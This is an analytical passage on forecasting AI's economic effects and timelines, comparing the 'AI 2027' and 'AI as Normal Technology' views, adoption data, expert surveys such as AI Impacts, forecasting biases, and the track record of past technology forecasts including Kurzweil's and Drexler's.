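In the *AI 2027* scenario, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and their co-authors, AI transforms AI research first. For that to happen, only a few companies need to adopt it, and their staff build AI and are keen to use it. These companies are far ahead of the rest of the economy in using AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

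By the time AI spreads widely in the scenario, it is superintelligent and can design products and robots, manage companies and advise governments. Competition between the United States and China leads both to create special economic zones, where AI systems can build factories without the usual regulations. Institutions there have a strong military reason to move fast, which factory owners in 1900 lacked.

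Narayanan and Kapoor say that Alexander sees recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a central point of disagreement and was surprised that their essay hardly mentioned it. They answered that they had left it out because it would not remove the limits outside the technology. But they said that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

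More intelligence would help with some of these limits. It could make products more reliable and easier to learn, and it could help new firms, which have no old way of working to reorganise. Suppose firms built around AI have 1% of a market, and the ratio of their share to everyone else's doubles each year. They would have half the market in under seven years, even if no older firm changed. That is much faster than electrification, but far slower than Kokotajlo's estimate. New firms would still have to obey the same laws as old ones.

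An extremely persuasive AI might weaken human resistance more directly. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for skill at forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and that trained teams with fairly simple software can already extract nearly all the information in the data.

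Later evidence on persuasion favours Alexander's side. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't refute the prediction, because giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests. Changing a law also takes more than one conversation. But a forecaster should no longer assume that people will remain the better persuaders.

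*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the inference from history. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This criticism is sound but limited. Both camps expect slow early effects, so such effects can't show which camp is right about what happens once AI can do most work. They do count against anyone who predicted large effects by now.

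Forecasts of a technology's capabilities and forecasts of its social effects need separate evidence, as Kokotajlo's own record shows. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* eerily accurate, but most of its predictions about social effects pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded. One essay is a small sample, but it suggests that skill at forecasting capabilities doesn't carry over to forecasting social effects.

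Some effects of a new technology require very little adoption. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he fears its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan, replying in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* for the Knight First Amendment Institute, agree that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They argue that the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, and they want governments to strengthen defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Forecasters therefore can't estimate when AI will cause serious harm by simply adding the lag that applies to economic growth.

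In a joint article for Asterisk, the "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" camps agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. They therefore disagree mainly about how soon such a system could exist and how much it could do from inside a laboratory. Both camps also support audits of AI companies and legal protection for outside safety researchers.

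### How far AI has spread

People who think AI is spreading unusually fast often point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. A popular chart compares it with Instagram, Facebook, Netflix and others. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison because social networks are of little use until other people join, and Netflix charged a subscription from the start. They also note that ChatGPT took another year to reach 200 million users, which they took as a sign that it had run out of curious early adopters. But growth recovered, and in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week.

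User counts are a poor measure of how people use a technology. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this evidence of slow diffusion. When GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically, use of the thinking models rose sharply. OpenAI was able to remove much of the barrier with a single product change because users didn't have to reorganise anything.

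Medicine shows a similar difference between kinds of use. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this use included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023.

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same question in a Census Bureau survey. At four percentage points every eight months, the share would take almost ten years to reach 80%.

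A straight line is a poor guide if adoption follows an S-curve. On a logistic curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate. At 18% the ratio is 0.22, and at 22% it is 0.28, so it grew by a factor of 1.28 in eight months. At 80% the ratio is 4, which is about 14 times the present figure. Getting there takes

8 × ln(4/0.282) / ln(0.282/0.2195) ≈ 85 months

or about seven years. The next table shows how the answer changes if the survey was wrong by one percentage point, or if 10% of firms never adopt AI.

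| Share of firms after eight months, starting from 18% | Years to 80%, if all firms eventually adopt | If 90% eventually adopt | On a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 9.4 | 11.1 | 13.1 |
| 22% | 7.1 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| 23% | 5.6 | 6.6 | 7.6 |

An error of one point moves the date by about 1.5 to 3.5 years, so eight months of data can't support a precise forecast. But the data do make it unlikely that most American firms will use AI by 2028, unless adoption speeds up a lot.

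Large companies are moving faster. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At that pace, the share would reach 80% in about three years, whether growth is linear or follows an S-curve. Large firms employ many people, so the share of workers affected may rise faster than the share of firms.

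Use can also deepen inside firms that have already adopted AI. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve once researchers count how intensively people use them. Spending on AI has grown faster than the number of firms using it. Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was just over $20 billion in 2025, and it had passed $40 billion by August 2026. Those sums include revenue from consumers and from customers outside the United States, so they only roughly indicate how much more American firms use AI.

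### Why use is not yet transformation

Narayanan's talk included an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%. These figures are more than a year old and probably too low now, but they show that widespread use can have a small effect on productivity.

Both ends of the range imply that AI made the hours in which people used it about 25% more productive. If people used AI for every working hour and the benefit per hour stayed the same, productivity would rise by 25%. Spread over ten years, that would add about 2.3% a year, roughly doubling the usual growth of American incomes until the ten years ended. Hanson made a similar point in response to Vinge in 1998, arguing that a one-time fall in the cost of some kinds of work brings a one-time jump in output rather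 than permanently faster growth.

Even a large gain at one task may not reach customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) summarises a study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. In McKinsey's survey, the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37% while the use of agents grew.

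Narayanan and Kapoor suggest two reasons for such results. Earlier technologies have already sped up much of the work that AI now does, so the remaining delays are elsewhere, often in regulation. In competitive fields, the benefits can also cancel out. If lawyers on both sides use AI to write longer arguments, the court has more to read and neither client is better off.

Jobs may also involve more than the tasks people list in describing them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Official projections now show radiology growing for decades. Narayanan doubts that this growth is due to anyone finding something radiologists do better than AI.

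Economy-wide figures can hide effects on particular groups. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Companies can change whom they hire without redesigning the whole organisation, so new workers may feel the effects of AI years before they appear in productivity statistics.

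An effect on hiring is still far from transformative change. Barnett's forecast in the first section concerned economic growth of 30% a year. If that growth came only from making workers more productive, their productivity would have to rise by 25% about every ten months. Each rise would be as large as the gain from using today's AI in every working hour. Organisations that take years to absorb one such gain could not keep up, so growth that fast would have to come mainly from firms that rely very little on people.

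## How forecasters judge difficulty

Forecasters who expect growth of 30% a year and those who expect decades of slow diffusion both start by judging how hard the remaining work is. Researchers have studied this by asking large numbers of AI experts for forecast dates, and by observing how people extend a trend or plan a task. The wording of a question changes the answers by decades.

### The AI Impacts surveys

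AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 (15% of those contacted) took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and many respondents received $50. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often and expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than others did, so their underrepresentation makes the published forecast slightly too late.

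Half the respondents gave the number of years until an outcome would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10 years, 20 years, and either 40 or 50 years. Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve of probability over time. Adamczewski (2024) published the median answers, before any processing, in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

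| Question | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

People who named a year gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Those who named a probability gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves within each group. The average reached 50% after 17 years for people who named a year and after 34 years for those who named a probability. The researchers then combined the two groups with equal weight.

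*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, found the same effect in every question about dates. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found that people who named years gave timelines 57% shorter than people who named probabilities. Nobody knows which form of question gives better forecasts. The answers may differ because people give a low probability when asked about the next ten years, but imagine that the event will happen when asked when it will be 90% likely.

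### Tasks and occupations

The difference between HLMI and FAOL is larger and harder to justify. In 2023 the median date for FAOL was 69 years later than the median date for HLMI. Both definitions excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

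| Year of survey | Median for HLMI | Years ahead | Median for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

A gap of more than fifty years has appeared in all four surveys, so one unusual sample can't explain it. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) also treats the two questions from 2016 as logically equivalent.

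Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they list several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought only of physical work when they read the word "occupation", or may have assumed that FAOL requires employers to adopt the machines, despite being told otherwise. The FAOL question also came after respondents had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated.

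The last explanation is the most interesting for the study of perceived difficulty. "Every task" is abstract, and it is easy to agree that machines will manage it one day. Someone who has just imagined a robot surgeon has thought of bleeding, unusual anatomy and equipment that fails. Full automation then seems further away, although the technology has not changed. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people about every task immediately after the questions about occupations.

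Respondents' choices for the last occupation are compatible with this explanation. Computing and mathematics received the most answers (91), ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). AI researchers know much more about what makes their own work hard than about what makes nursing hard. Programming has since become one of the areas where AI has advanced fastest.

Adamczewski combined the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions and got a median of 2073. He had found that of seven academic works that quoted a date from the survey, six quoted only the HLMI date and none quoted only the FAOL date. A single figure would at least stop people from choosing the date they prefer. But 2073 lies between two judgements that can't both be right, and the survey didn't ask anyone for a combined date.

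It also conceals wide disagreement. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%. On FAOL by 2100, one large group put the chance near zero and another near 100%. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked people how much their views on HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much".

### A later survey with earlier dates

AI Impacts ran its most recent survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. The median forecast for HLMI moved five years earlier, to 2042, and the median for FAOL moved 18 years earlier, to 2098. The response rate was about 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish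 less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they don't reflect new AI capabilities from 2025 or 2026.

Between 2022 and 2023, experts' median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while their dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year, and 11 of the 32 moved later. If experts had built their HLMI forecasts from estimates for such tasks, the two sets of dates should have moved by more similar amounts. Many seem to have changed their general impression of how hard AI is after ChatGPT appeared, but barely changed their estimates for individual tasks.

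### Asking about the past instead

Since 2012, Hanson has asked AI researchers he met what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous twenty years. They can answer by judging past progress, without making a prediction. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) reports that most answered less than 10%. A field that covered 10% in twenty years would need another 180 years at the same rate.

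The method is appealing because it asks people about work they have seen, but it is weak in how Hanson uses their answers. The next table applies the simple model of the date from the first section, on the assumption that any acceleration was already under way during the twenty years.

| Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Years left if progress is constant | If it accelerates by 3% a year | By 7% a year |
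|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 54 | 29 |
| 5% | 380 | 75 | 39 |

With modest acceleration, the same answers give dates within this century, and at 7% they give dates around the middle of it. But neither Hanson's respondents nor those in the 2023 survey give good evidence about g. Only one of the researchers Hanson asked had noticed any acceleration, and that was in the slowest-moving subfield. Most respondents to the 2023 survey said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. Their median time in the area was only five years, so a typical respondent was comparing two periods of about two and a half years, which is too short to reveal a long-run trend.

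Hanson's sample was also small and informal, and anyone who can look back over twenty years in a subfield has probably spent them on its older methods. Since then, a single method, training large networks on a great deal of data, has advanced many subfields at once. A specialist in translation or image recognition could have judged their own field's progress accurately and still have missed this broader change. Researchers also have to estimate the whole distance before they can say what share of it their field has covered, so their answers still depend on how difficult they think the problem is.

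### How people extend a growing series

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for an intuitive guess at its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so continuing the pattern gives roughly 22,000. In experiments of this kind, it was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

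Economists call this error exponential growth bias. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for it in national surveys that asked American households to imagine buying $1,000 worth of furniture in twelve monthly instalments, then estimate the total they would repay and the interest rate this implied. Someone who repays $1,200 might say 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Almost everyone gave too low a rate, and households that made larger errors tended to borrow more and save less. Some of this error comes from overlooking the shrinking debt rather than misjudging growth, so the pollution experiment is more direct evidence for technology forecasts.

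Even that experiment doesn't show that low forecasts of technological progress are mistaken. Participants had to continue a pattern the experimenters had chosen, but real growth can slow. A person who guesses low may be misjudging the arithmetic or may sensibly doubt that the pattern will last.

Recent forecasts of AI's time horizon raise the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. When the survey began, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The institute also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours.

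| Basis of the forecast | Date for eight hours at 80% success |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 4.2 months, as the UK AI Security Institute measured | early 2027 |
| A straight line through the panel's own forecast for the end of 2026 | mid to late 2028 |
| Median superforecaster | 2028 |
| Median expert | 2030 |

The superforecasters' date roughly matches a straight-line extrapolation, and the experts' date is even later. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so an expert who accepts both medians expects progress to slow dramatically in 2027. Nothing in the data available that spring pointed to such an abrupt slowdown, and one model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. There are still credible reasons to expect some slowdown, such as limits on how fast companies can increase spending on reinforcement learning. Exponential growth bias plausibly explains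 part of the gap, though this can't be proved from the medians of two separate questions.

### How people plan

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the habit of expecting one's own project to go as planned even when similar projects usually ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The average prediction was 34 days, or 49 days if everything went as badly as possible. The students took about 55 days, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

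Participants who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about how the work would go and hardly mentioned earlier work that had overrun. When the experimenters told people to connect their past experience with the present task, they stopped underestimating how long their own tasks would take. People also didn't underestimate how long other people would take. An engineer's prediction of when her own laboratory will finish its next system is therefore more suspect than an outsider's, although her greater knowledge of the system counts in her favor.

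The two mistakes push forecasts in opposite directions because they concern different quantities. People who extend a curve by eye give too little weight to compounding, so they underestimate the growth rate g and predict a date that is too late. People who imagine the steps to a goal leave out the ones that will go wrong, so they underestimate the distance D and predict a date that is too early. The next table shows both errors for a problem that would take 100 years at today's pace, when progress accelerates by 7% a year.

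| What the forecaster perceives | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The true distance and growth | 30 years |
| Half the distance | 21 years |
| Half the growth | 43 years |
| Half the distance and half the growth | 29 years |

In the last row, the forecaster badly misjudges both the obstacles and the acceleration, but the errors nearly cancel, so the forecast date is almost right. Correcting only one of the errors would make the forecast worse.

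Which mistake matters more depends on how a person forecasts. A calculator removes exponential growth bias from a fitted trend, so Kokotajlo had a point in 2023 when he refused to lengthen a forecast based on a measured trend just because plans tend to overrun. The experiments support that distinction. But no measured trend extends all the way to the automation of remote work. A forecaster also has to imagine the steps between a high test score and a system that can replace an employee. That part of the forecast is a plan, and it is easy to leave out the adoption lags described in the previous section. Counting how long earlier projects took, as Davidson did with his reference classes, helps the forecaster account for overruns.

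### Dates within a lifetime

People often suspect that early forecasters predicted the transformation they hoped for would arrive just in time for them to enjoy it. Some call this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Good's and Vinge's famous forecasts seem to fit. Both men were in their late forties when they published them, and the latest date each gave fell in his mid-eighties.

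Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive shortly before the end of their own lives. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* used 95 dated predictions from a collection that went back to the 1950s. If the tendency existed, a person of 30 who expects to live to 80 should predict AI in a little under 50 years, and a person of 60 in a little under 20. They found no such pattern. AI Impacts re-examined the data and found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the number of years until the predicted date, where the tendency would produce a strong negative one.

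The data instead showed that more than a third of the forecasters predicted human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing. Experts did this about as often as non-experts. Most people who write about AI can expect to live another twenty years, so many of them do predict human-level AI within their lifetimes, but they would do so even if they never thought about their own deaths.

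Armstrong and Sotala suggested that such a date is near enough to attract interest and far enough away that nobody will soon prove the forecaster wrong. Selection is another possible explanation. Their collection contains statements that people chose to make, and someone who expects AI in 150 years has little reason to announce it. AI Impacts found that the median date in surveys is roughly a decade later than in voluntary statements. A pattern in published predictions is therefore only weak evidence about what most experts believed.

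Who chooses to respond still affects a survey's forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median forecast of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) among participants in the project's survey. The survey's definition of HLMI covers only cognitive tasks, which makes it easier to meet than the one in the AI Impacts surveys. But people who volunteer to forecast AI for the project are also likely to expect rapid progress.

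### How the dates move

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates than those volunteers. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

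Those dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't happen this century. Including that chance lowers the experts' estimates from 50% to 40% by 2050 and from 75% to 60% by 2065, so they consider AGI as likely as not by around 2057.

This AGI needs no robots and may cost five times as much as a person, so in those respects it should be easier to build than HLMI. The panel nevertheless expects it later than the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 expected HLMI. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and it was predicting what a majority of its own members would agree on. That agreement may come years after the system is built. Questions about other people's future opinions are also easy to misread. According to a note in Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report after readers pointed out that it had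 misinterpreted the answers to one such question.

To see how opinions had changed, the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. On the scale it used, 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Over nine months of AI progress, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals barely changed their answers, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a full level.

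Forecasts also moved later in earlier surveys. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved almost three decades later, while the median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) did not change. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019 gave later dates for human-level AI the second time.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, updates them continuously. Sarma and colleagues note that its forecasts for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, which put the date around 2030. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version. The date for the stronger version was about two years later than the 2025 forecast, even though AI systems had improved a great deal in between.

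The forecast date for AGI can move later even if forecasters don't come to think the problem is harder. Someone who gives AGI a constant chance each year always expects to wait the same number of years, so their forecast date moves one year later with every year that passes without AGI. This alone could account for about a year and a half of the change. To tell whether participants have changed their minds about the difficulty, one has to look at the length of the expected wait, which rose from about five years to a little over six.

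People can also expect a technology soon while believing it is hard to build. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 22% thought that AGI already existed, 44% expected it within five years, and 52% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. If no one who thought AGI already existed also thought it required a breakthrough, at least 18% must have expected both the breakthrough and AGI within five years. The sample is too small for the exact share to mean much, but the result suggests that people who expect AGI soon don't always believe today's methods are enough.

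The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the AI Impacts surveys has moved earlier three times in a row, by one, 13 and five years. If forecasters can predict the direction of their next revision, they should make it now. Three revisions are too few to establish a pattern, and most of the movement came in the year after ChatGPT appeared. But a researcher who gave 2060 in 2022 and 2042 in 2024 has reason to ask which part of the problem they had thought was harder than it is, and whether they still overestimate its difficulty.

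## How past forecasts misjudged difficulty

Old forecasts show how well people judged difficulty in advance. If an invention arrives long after its forecast date, the forecaster probably overlooked some of the work, while an early arrival means that the work was easier than it looked or that more people did it. Several researchers have graded large sets of old forecasts, which avoids picking a famous success or failure to suit an argument.

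### Grading forecasts in bulk

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale. About 45 received an average rating of at least "a good prediction" that had come true.

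Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. They also gave a second list of less likely developments, with odds ranging from one in six to five in six. From that range, Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, infers that they gave each item on the first list a chance above 83%, so they should have expected more than 83 successes.

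The judges gave their best ratings to predictions of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasting and lasers, and some of their worst to predictions of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* divides the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, but no more than 50% were right in any other field.

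Albright attributes the difference to sustained trends in computing, where capabilities kept rising and costs kept falling. But other fields had trends too. The economist John Kay points out that someone who projected the historical pace of progress forward from 1966 would have expected far too much in materials, transport and drugs, and too little only in electronics. By his account, Kahn and Wiener were wrong about physical technology because they expected past rates of progress to continue, and those rates fell.

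Later studies used larger or more varied samples. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon significantly affected accuracy. They checked 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the economy. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti asked ten senior scientists working for the US Army to grade 81 forecasts for 2020, taken from five publications, one of them a novel.

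| Study | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Average rating of "good" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Event within 30% of the forecast period, early or late | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead; 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | The same, or within the range the forecaster gave | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | Working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the difference between 14% and 76% could come from the scoring. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2008. The 30% rule allows an error of seven and a half years, so this forecast fails because it was off by twelve. Kott and Perconti would count it as fully correct. They also counted a forecast as correct if the system had passed its tests but no army used it. When they instead counted the statements that pointed to a promising line of research,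 the success rate rose to 89%. That rate is weak evidence about difficulty, because a technology can stay promising for a century.

The evidence that longer-range forecasts are less accurate is also mixed. Mullins found success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The 30% rule favors distant forecasts because it allows them a larger error in years, but Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found that success rates fell steeply with distance. The two samples covered different subjects and came from different documents, so neither result is conclusive.

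Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Mullins's data don't support the claim about experts. Only 19 of the 58 events that experts predicted had happened, compared with 52 of 78 predicted from quantitative trends. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so that report's weaknesses may explain the result.

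Both studies report that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. But Mullins could calculate a timing error only for events that had happened. Of the 423 events in her main analysis, 187 had not, and these made up more than two thirds of the failures. Some were forecasts of quantities such as national income, which can be wrong without anything being late. However, an invention that still doesn't exist decades after its forecast date is late by an unknown amount. Leaving such inventions out makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were.

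Mullins also concluded that every method beat a random guess, but her test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, not that it was better. The expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 21% for her simulated guesses. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds the simulated guesses unconvincing. He thinks we can learn little from studies like these, because most old forecasts are vague, state no probability and have no simple baseline to compare them with. One forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and a judge could reasonably call it right or wrong.

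### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reached a more favourable verdict in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes, where he called the record of three science-fiction writers "fine". Isaac Asimov got about half his predictions right, including many that were far from obvious. Arthur C. Clarke was right about as often, but his correct predictions were less impressive. Robert Heinlein got about 35% right. Most of the predictions looked at least 30 years ahead.

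The programmer Dan Luu took futurists from a Wikipedia list, to avoid choosing them himself, and examined which of their prediction methods had worked. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises his verdict as "quite bad". He considers this a reason to distrust current attempts to plan for the distant future.

Karnofsky and Luu examined different people and judged predictions by different standards. Karnofsky gave credit for foreseeing something surprising, such as Asimov's 1964 prediction that people would use a telephone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. Luu wanted to know whether a futurist's reasoning would produce accurate forecasts again, and a lucky or loosely worded success is no evidence of that. Neither approach has an obvious passing score, because being right half the time is excellent for someone making long-shot guesses but poor for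 someone who claims to be nearly certain.

Karnofsky also thinks people put much less work into the old predictions than into today's forecasts about AI. If so, a bad record would be only weak evidence against the newer forecasts. Luu's question is more useful for judging difficulty, because a success rate alone doesn't show which assumption failed.

### Kurzweil's predictions

Scores for the accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions vary widely depending on the judge. In 2010 he reviewed his 1999 predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct. Hinesight, a futurist's blog, reports that he called 78% "dead on" and 3% wrong. Stuart Armstrong, who also studied predictions of human-level AI, gave the predictions to independent volunteers, who found them right about as often as wrong and could not decide on slightly more than 10%. *Assessing Kurzweil* calls him an acceptable forecaster with "very poor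 self-assessment". Luu, who judged a wider set of predictions more strictly, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

Kurzweil did worse over a longer period. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) divides his forecasts for that year into 105 statements, and volunteers judged more than half of them false, including the forecast that life expectancy would exceed 100. He had assumed that medicine would advance as computing did.

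He was also too optimistic about computing itself. In his 2001 essay, he predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, by about 2023. That year's leading consumer graphics card cost about $1,600, slightly less than $1,000 in 2001 money. It could do about 8 × 10^13 ordinary calculations per second, 1/240 of what he had predicted. With the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use, it still reached only about 1/30. At one doubling a year, those gaps amount to eight and five years.

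The historian Henry Adams extended an accelerating trend too far before Kurzweil did. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how Adams started from the rate at which coal output doubled and formulated a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, microscopic machines that would build objects by placing reactive molecules in exact positions. Assemblers could build more assemblers, so manufacturing would become extremely cheap. In 1995, he told *Wired* magazine that the first one would exist in 2015.

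Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that molecular assemblers could never work. He said an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and that its "fingers" would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they carried. Drexler replied that his design did not need to hold every atom, and that ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins, already assemble molecules in a programmed order. Smalley answered that biological machinery depends on water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals.

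The ribosome is good evidence that molecular machines can build things precisely, but weaker evidence that one could build almost anything, as Drexler's economic forecast required. A US National Research Council committee concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve, and it recommended experiments.

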